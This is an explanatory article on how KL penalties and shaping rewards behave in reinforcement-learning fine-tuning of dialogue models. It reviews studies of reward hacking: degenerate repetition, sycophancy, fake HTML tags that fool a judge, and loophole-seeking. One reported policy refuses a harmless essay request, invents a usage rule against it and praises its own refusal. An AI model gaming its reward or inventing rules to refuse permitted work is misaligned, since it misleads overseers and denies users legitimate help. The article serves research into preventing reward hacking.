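# How KL penalties and added rewards fail when language models are trained for dialogue by reinforcement learning

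## What are the KL penalty and reward shaping, and why are they used?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards for them, and adjusting its behaviour to earn more. Developers use it to fine-tune language models that have already learned to predict text, so that the models converse better, follow instructions or solve problems. The reward may come from a program that checks an answer, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers often modify this reward before training on it. They commonly penalise the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, to help keep its language sensible. When the main reward comes rarely or late, they may also use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate progress, good style, curiosity and the like to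 help the model learn faster.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model itself. Given a prompt, the model generates one token after another until the reply ends. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

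The same framework extends to conversations of several turns. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) treated everything the person and the chatbot had written so far as the state, and the person's next message as the environment's response. Their chatbot chose each token from a vocabulary of 20,000, so even a ten-token reply had about 10^43 possible forms.

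No program can compute how good a conversation was, so developers usually train a reward model to estimate it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of the same text. They then trained a reward model to score the chosen continuations above the others. Finally, they trained the policy, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, to produce text that scored well. They did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which raises the probability of better-than-expected outputs in small steps.

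The score is a proxy reward that only approximates what the designers want, and it is least trustworthy on text unlike anything the human judges saw. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. When the policy had to continue a passage about a woman's love for a man, it wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

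### The penalty and its optimum

To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy, and compare the two as training goes on. The reference policy is usually the model from which training started. For a prompt $x$ and replies $y$, the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

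The KL divergence is the average, over replies sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A reply with a log-ratio of one nat is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

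KL divergence is not symmetric. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that because the samples come from the policy, the penalty is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. A reply's probability is a product over tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, which trainers can compute from the two models' outputs. They estimate the average log-ratio from samples, and some estimation methods introduce errors.

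Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and beta sets how heavily divergence counts. Beta works as an exchange rate: at a beta of 0.1, a drift of one more nat is worthwhile only if it brings at least 0.1 more reward. The number therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by giving the reward a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the reference policy.

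This objective has an exact solution. Taking $-\beta$ outside the average gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$. That puts the product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ in the denominator. Over all replies this product does not sum to one, so divide it by its total, $Z(x)$, to get a proper distribution:

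$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective is now $-\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change the last term, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which gives each reply a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference".

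Suppose that only three replies to a prompt are possible. Reply A is a stock answer with a reference probability of 0.70 and a reward of 0. Reply B is more specific, with probability 0.29 and reward 1. Reply C is rare, with probability 0.01, and has a reward of 3. The formula gives these best policies:

| Beta | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
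| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.5 |

When beta is 10, the policy barely changes, even though reply C scores far better than the reply it usually gives. When beta is 1, the policy spreads its probability over all three replies. When beta is 0.25, reply C has about 99% of the probability. The change is abrupt because beta is in an exponential. Reply C becomes the most probable reply once beta falls below about 0.59.

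The reference policy also limits which replies the optimal policy can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that a reply with zero probability under the reference must also have zero probability under the optimal policy. Language models rarely rule out a token completely, but the probability of a long reply can be extremely small. If one reply is 10^30 times less probable than another under the reference, its reward must be higher by 69 times beta for the optimal policy to make the two equally likely.

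### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, noticed that the formula for the best policy has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, which describes what text is likely before accounting for the reward. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the best policy, $\pi^*$, is the posterior.

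Their derivation introduces a binary variable for whether a text is optimal and sets the probability that it is to $\exp(r)$. Rewards must therefore never be positive, or the probability would exceed one. Bayes' rule then yields the distribution of texts conditional on optimality, which is $\pi^*$ with a beta of 1. Training with the KL penalty raises a lower bound on the log-probability of optimality. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means looking for the closest match to a posterior among the distributions that a given model can represent.

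Among the three replies, reply C starts at odds of 1 to 70 against reply A. At a beta of 1, its reward of 3 counts as evidence of about 20 to 1 in its favour, which changes the odds to 20 to 70, or 0.12 to 0.41 in the table. Choosing a lower beta means trusting the reward more. At a beta of 0.25, the same reward counts as evidence of about 163,000 to 1.

On this view the penalty is needed even when the reward has no flaws, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible text. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise treats KL regularisation as a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution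 is useful even for translation or summarisation, where a single best output might seem enough. It carries information about the model's uncertainty, and a model's single most probable output is often poor. The case for keeping a full distribution is stronger in conversation, where many different replies can serve a person equally well.

They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They observe that maximising reward without the KL term degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence without any reinforcement learning work well. This conclusion is more open to dispute than the mathematics, and they concede that the Bayesian view does little to help choose settings such as beta. It also doesn't improve the reward model, which is still a proxy, so a policy can still find outputs that it scores wrongly.

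### From melodies to chat models

The KL penalty predates today's language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to the fine-tuning of neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze one copy as the prior, and rewarded a trainable copy for following rules from a composition textbook. Excessively repeated runs made up 63.3% of notes in the original network's melodies and almost none after fine-tuning. A comparison network that learned from the rules alone forgot the songs, and by the end the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, about the same as for random choices among 38 actions.

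The same work describes an early case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers want. In an experiment where a network generated drug-like molecules as strings of characters, it could score well by producing the single letter "N" again and again, or long chains of carbon atoms. The researchers added penalties to prevent this.

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used the penalty in open-ended conversation, with rewards based mostly on how people reacted to the chatbot. Crowd workers talked with several versions and rated each on five seven-point scales. The three versions with a KL penalty had average total scores of 14.0 to 14.7, and the three without it scored 10.6 to 11.9. The penalty prevented damage, but the penalised versions were not rated higher in quality than the original model before reinforcement learning, even though they earned more of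 the rewarded reactions.

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to large pretrained language models and human judgements. They gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because the judges evaluated style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

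They also ran into a practical problem: runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust beta during training. With $D_t$ for the current divergence and $D^*$ for the target, the controller computes the relative error $e_t$, clips it to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes beta in proportion:

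$$e_t = \min\left(0.2,\ \max\left(-0.2,\ \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\right)\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\, e_t)\,\beta_t.$$

Beta rises when the policy has drifted further than the target, which makes the error $e_t$ positive, and falls when the policy is closer than the target. With a target of 10 nats and a current value of 11, the error is 0.1 and beta grows by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so beta needs at least about 35 updates to double. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 6 nats when they trained for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, 10 nats means that a typical token is about one and a half times as probable under the new policy as under the old.

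Training may not reach the best policy that the formula describes. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, training on their usual two million samples left a considerable gap, and longer training closed most of it. They also found that allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural.

Developers of chat models adopted the same recipe, generally with a small fixed beta. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, compared several values of beta. Human ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values do not carry over to other reward scales, but the pattern matches the three-reply example, in which beta is useful only within a narrow range and causes trouble above or below it.

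According to Lambert's textbook, the KL penalty is the most popular form of restraint in learning from human feedback as of 2026, but many developers have dropped it in training for reasoning and for software agents. The team behind the Chinese model GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", according to Lambert's lecture, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference policy. In Lambert's own work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set beta to 0. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several other studies that report better performance without a KL term.

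The theory concerns where unlimited optimisation would end, and training runs stop before that point, so these results do not contradict it. The results also come mainly from tasks in which a program can verify the answer. Lambert considers rewards based on such checks much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, but conversation can seldom be checked this way. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, which is that the penalty helps to prevent incoherent output but also limits how far the policy can move.

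### Shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards

Timing is also a problem in conversations. A support chat may run for twenty turns before anyone knows whether it solved the customer's problem, and a single score at the end gives little information about which turns helped. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional conversations with a simulated user, describes the typical case, in which some turns improve the user's state and others worsen it, but the final reward cannot show which are which. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task and then gives every turn in the attempt the same credit. *MICA* (2026), on emotional support, makes the same criticism of methods that reduce a whole dialogue to one reward.

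The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward during training that guides the learner towards the main goal. If $s$ is the shaping reward and $w$ its weight, the policy trains on $r + ws$ instead of $r$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but many of those used for dialogue lack this guarantee.

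Shaping rewards for dialogue come from different sources. *EIBench* takes them from the simulator, which updates the user's emotional state after each reply. A turn earns reward for leaving the user less upset or more willing to talk. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents with one reward for the whole session and another for each turn. The per-turn reward comes from hand-written rules about repetition, length, style and tone. *UserRL* (2025) starts from the rewards that its simulated environments already give at each turn. Because these are often too sparse, it tests several ways of transforming them, one of which credits each turn with the discounted sum of later rewards. If only the fourth turn earns a point and the discount is 0.9, the four turns receive 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so an early question that made the success possible is also rewarded.

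An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that depends on the model's own knowledge, confidence or sense of novelty, or on a model of the user, instead of on success at the task. The term comes from psychology, where it describes behaviour that people engage in for its own sake (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. In dialogue, an intrinsic reward often also serves as a shaping reward.

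*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), for example, proposes an added reward for training a chatbot to adapt to different types of user. Without it, the reward for adapting arrives only at the end of a conversation, which gives the model so little to learn from that it tends to settle on behaviour that suits the majority. The added reward comes when the chatbot learns about the user's type during the conversation, which encourages it to ask a revealing question early.

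The strength of the KL penalty, beta, affects how much an added reward changes the policy. With a shaping reward, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp((r + ws)/\beta)$, so the bonus $ws$ is also divided by beta. At a beta of 0.02, a bonus of 0.1 makes a reply about 148 times as probable as an otherwise equal reply without it. A small beta amplifies every reward in the sum, including one that the designer meant as a minor hint.

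### Exploitation and stalling

KL penalties and added rewards can each fail in two ways. In exploitation, the policy raises the proxy reward or an added reward in a way that does not serve the designers' goals. In stalling, training makes little or no progress because the penalty or an added reward outweighs or hides the main reward.

The choice of beta trades the risk of learning too little against the risk of exploiting the reward model's errors. If reply C in the example is an excellent answer that the original model seldom finds, a beta of 10 stalls training, since the policy still gives the stock answer about two times in three. If reply C is instead empty flattery that the reward model has overrated, a beta of 0.25 produces a policy that flatters 99% of the time. The rewards and reference probabilities are the same in both cases, so the objective provides no way to distinguish them.

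Added rewards carry the same two risks. A chatbot that earns 0.1 for every turn in which it asks a question can collect 2 points over twenty turns, twice the final reward of 1 for solving the person's problem. If the questions prolong the conversation without helping, the policy is exploiting the bonus. If the bonus varies much more between conversations than the final reward does, it can obscure the final reward's signal and stall progress on the real task.

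## Does a KL penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

A KL penalty usually slows the exploitation of a flawed reward but rarely prevents it. The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty also improves the best result that training can reach. Suppose a policy's replies start getting worse after 1,000 training steps with the penalty and after 200 without it. The penalty gives developers more time to notice the problem. But unless it also leads training to better replies, they could have had an equally good model by stopping the unpenalised run before its replies got worse.

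### The gold reward experiments

Measuring exploitation requires knowing how good the replies really are, and having people judge them throughout many training runs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they trained versions of GPT-3 to score well on a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

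The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and $b$ is unrelated to the penalty weight beta. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak gold score at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$. The score returns to its starting value at $d = \exp(a/b)$, which is larger by a factor of $e$. According to the formula, a policy loses all its gain in gold score once its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

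Independent noise in the proxy would not cause this fall if the noise and the gold score were both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, but more slowly. Some other kind of error must be involved, such as heavy-tailed error, where a few replies get proxy scores that are far too high.

The same curve appears with direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

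Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty's weight, beta, all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence from the initial policy. A heavier penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, an effect they described as akin to early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality.

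They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the starting model even in runs with no KL penalty (beta is zero). They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

### How much divergence the data can support

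If the penalty mainly sets a stopping point, developers need to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from the KL budget $K$ (the total divergence allowed) and the number $M$ of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

Their model treats the true rewards of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any positive number $t$, a policy with a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference can raise its average true reward by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the bound, which is why the square root of KL divergence is the natural scale.

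The comparisons impose a second limit, because they carry information only about the replies that people compared. If a fraction $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the full bound on the gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the bound, and the policy risks optimising the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit slowly. When $p$ is 0.001, the limit is about 6.4 nats with 300,000 comparisons and about 8.7 nats with 3 million.

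Aouad and colleagues found that the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward when they tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons. They selected or reweighted sampled replies instead of running reinforcement learning. Their numbers may not apply to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it uses far more divergence than selection does for the same improvement. The dependence on data should apply more generally. A KL penalty can keep a policy within the range that the data supports, but it can't extend that range.

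### A sweep with language-model judges

Many developers now use a language model as a judge in place of a conventional reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-standard design with such judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored each reply from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Some of the smaller judges reasoned in writing before scoring, while the non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. They then trained policies with GRPO on about 117,000 prompts, using a small judge's score as the reward, and had the gold judge score the policies' replies to 1,000 other prompts.

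Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. To test whether a penalty would help, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against their largest non-reasoning judge, Qwen3-14B, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at all five weights.

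Fine-tuning raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect, so the judge was not obviously poor. But this agreement was measured on replies from ordinary models, and the policy soon wrote other kinds of replies.

The formula for the best policy suggests why the penalty's weight, beta, made so little difference. Raising beta leaves the flawed score unchanged and shrinks the advantage of every high-scoring reply, whether or not that score is accurate.

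The KL weights were also small relative to the reward. GRPO normally divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts, so at a weight of 0.1, a gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for roughly 10 nats of divergence. That leaves a lot of room for exploits. A much heavier penalty would presumably have prevented the hacking by preventing most of the learning. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studied rewards from automatic checks, raising the KL weight, beta, to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

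Using a better judge helped more than increasing the KL penalty. With larger non-reasoning judges, reward hacking began later and the policies reached a higher peak gold score. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept gaining gold score until the end of training, but when Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the policies were exploiting the gold judge too. Asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, one policy refused, made up a usage rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Gold scores therefore only approximate quality, and experiments that rely on them can miss exploits that work on both the training judge and the gold judge.

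Results from a different kind of task agree with the sweep. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules that contained loopholes. A KL penalty only slightly changed how the models searched for loopholes, and as long as a rewarded loophole remained, the models adapted towards it.

### The case for the penalty

Other experiments show large benefits from the penalty. It keeps text fluent, as early work on chatbots and GPT-2 found, and it can prevent a complete collapse. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained a language model using a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

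This comparison shows that the penalty prevents damage within a run of a given length, but the unpenalised run may have produced a checkpoint as good as the penalised policy, or better, before it collapsed.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a fairer test, because they stopped all their runs early according to the win rate during training. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the replies with reference answers and produced these win rates:

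| Training method | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty beat unpenalised training at every size, even with early stopping. This is the best evidence that it can raise the highest quality reached, and it conflicts with the finding of Gao and colleagues. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, since Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty and had no equivalent setting to tune in unpenalised training. They also used a simpler algorithm that made one update per batch, while Gao and colleagues used PPO, which has a built-in limit on each update. An explicit penalty may add more when the algorithm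 itself limits updates less.

Even if the penalty is no more than early stopping, it has a practical advantage because developers can compute KL divergence throughout training but can't observe the true reward. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence. A KL limit that works for a small model may therefore suit a larger one trained on the same reward model. Developers would need to revise it for a new reward model or a different training algorithm.

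### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation, the most successful method in the table, does not restrict the distance from the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues started from the idea that many exploits are fragile. One of their policies, trained on school mathematics with a language model as the judge, learned to confuse the judge with excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. A slightly different format might not have worked. Such an exploit is a sharp peak in the reward, where a small change to the policy greatly lowers the score.

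The method steers training towards flatter peaks by penalising the steepness of the reward. If $J(\theta)$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$, the new objective is

$$J(\theta) - \gamma \,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Computing the exact gradient of the second term would be expensive. The trainer instead moves the parameters a small step along the ordinary gradient, computes the gradient again, and divides the change by the size of the step. It reuses the same replies for both calculations. In one set of experiments this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

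The theoretical argument links flatness to accuracy. If the true reward changes gradually between similar replies, a proxy that gives two nearly identical replies very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a flat peak seldom produces such pairs, so the proxy makes fewer errors of this kind on its replies. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested the link experimentally and found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's replies as the gradient shrank.

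The benefit was largest where the judge was easy to exploit. In the mathematics task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 37.5% of questions correctly before training. After training against the language-model judge, it answered 1.9% correctly with no penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. When a program checked the answers instead, the three results were much closer, at 72.9%, 72.4% and 75.7%.

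The table also includes reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. Each reset multiplies the reference by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the best policy after $i$ rounds is the same as for a single round with beta divided by $i$. Yet in a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed beta matched them. The result therefore also depends on the path that training takes, which the formula for the best policy does not include.

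Gradient regularisation can't detect a flat error. If a reward model overrates agreement with the user however it is phrased, small changes to a flattering reply will not reduce its score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour flat but wrong peaks, although they saw no case of it. This is a serious gap for dialogue, since flaws such as flattery probably do not depend on exact wording.

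Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the direction of individual updates, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. An error in the reward model does the most harm when it puts a reply on the wrong side of its group's average score, because training then makes a bad reply more probable or a good one less so. For each reply, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move its score across the average, and they give less weight in training to replies that need only a tiny change. In tests on summarisation and AlpacaFarm, their method had the highest win rate in most settings.

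### Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues kept the idea of staying close to a reference policy but changed how to measure closeness. They call a reward a useful proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they call the result reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. This leads to a guarantee based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the policy of the probability ratio minus one:

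$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

Let $c$ be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. When the lower bound on the true gain is negative, improvement is not guaranteed.

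The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so replies that are rare under the reference model increase the chi-squared divergence far more. A policy that always gives a reply with a reference probability of one in a million has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The square root of its chi-squared divergence, which the guarantee uses, is about 1,000. If the reply were a million times rarer, the KL divergence would only double, but the square root of the chi-squared divergence would rise to about a million.

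In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty produced a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for KL. Chi-squared was also more consistent. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.07 with chi-squared and 0.27 with KL. The difference in true reward is too small to be strong evidence that either penalty is better.

Changing what the penalty compares had larger effects, though not in language tasks. The usual penalty compares the trained and reference policies' action probabilities in each state the trained policy reaches. An occupancy penalty compares how often the two policies reach each state. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy could stay close to the reference in its actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, yet eventually move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands).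 Training with the best KL penalty on actions gave a score of −73.4, while a chi-squared penalty on occupancy raised the score to −47.6.

The two comparisons are equivalent for single chatbot replies, so Laidlaw and colleagues had no separate occupancy result for language. They expect the difference to matter when training covers several turns. For example, a chatbot could become slightly more agreeable at each turn and lead its users into conversations that the original model would seldom have had. An occupancy penalty might penalize this drift, but trainers can't calculate it directly. They have to train another network to estimate it, and those estimates can also be wrong.

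### Bounding the reward

Exploits often earn extreme scores, so another approach limits how much any score can count. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare the policy's reply with a reply from the reference model to the same prompt. They subtract the reference reply's score from the policy's and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

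$$r_{\text{bounded}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r - r_{\text{ref}}))}.$$

A reply that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998. The first two points raise the reward much more than the next four, so the policy gains little extra reward from extreme scores.

Bounding the reward also gives the KL penalty a much better chance of counteracting it. At a beta of 0.1, a raw advantage of 6 points multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, relative to the reference reply. Two bounded rewards differ by at most 1, so the multiplier is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

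Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and compared each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, ordinary training gave a length-adjusted win rate of only 0.1% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, while the bounded reward gave 70.8%. Rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, but clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, perhaps because the limits rose along with the scores. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

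The main reported benefit is that the policy keeps both a high reward and a high win rate for longer, so developers can stop training at a good point without timing it precisely. Part of this benefit comes from steadier training of the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future reward. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. The sigmoid keeps replies in the same order, so if the reward model scores an exploit above a good answer, the bounded reward does too, but by a smaller margin.

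### Correcting the reward before and during training

None of these methods changes the score that the reward model gives a bad reply. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses expert labels to correct the reward model before policy training begins, and focuses on errors that are rare in ordinary output. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 from the original model is bad and that the reward model scores it 1 point above a good one. A sample of 100 replies would contain no bad ones about 90% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, however, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward gives bad replies about 96% of its probability, at a divergence of only 6.4 nats.

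Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing different replies for the experts to label. They first optimise a model against the uncorrected judge, which brings out the replies that the judge overrates. They then sample replies from that model, and are more likely to keep a reply the less probable it is. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's replies did not. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which they concede is usually impossible to verify.

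A correction made in advance can miss exploits that appear later in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for them during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It describes each habit as a rule, and a smaller model checks every new reply against all the current rules. Each violation lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The system drops a rule once no sampled reply breaks it.

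This method, called Dynalize, was tested in clinical counselling and creative writing, using a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Two outside benchmarks measured quality, MindEval for counselling conversations and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
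| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
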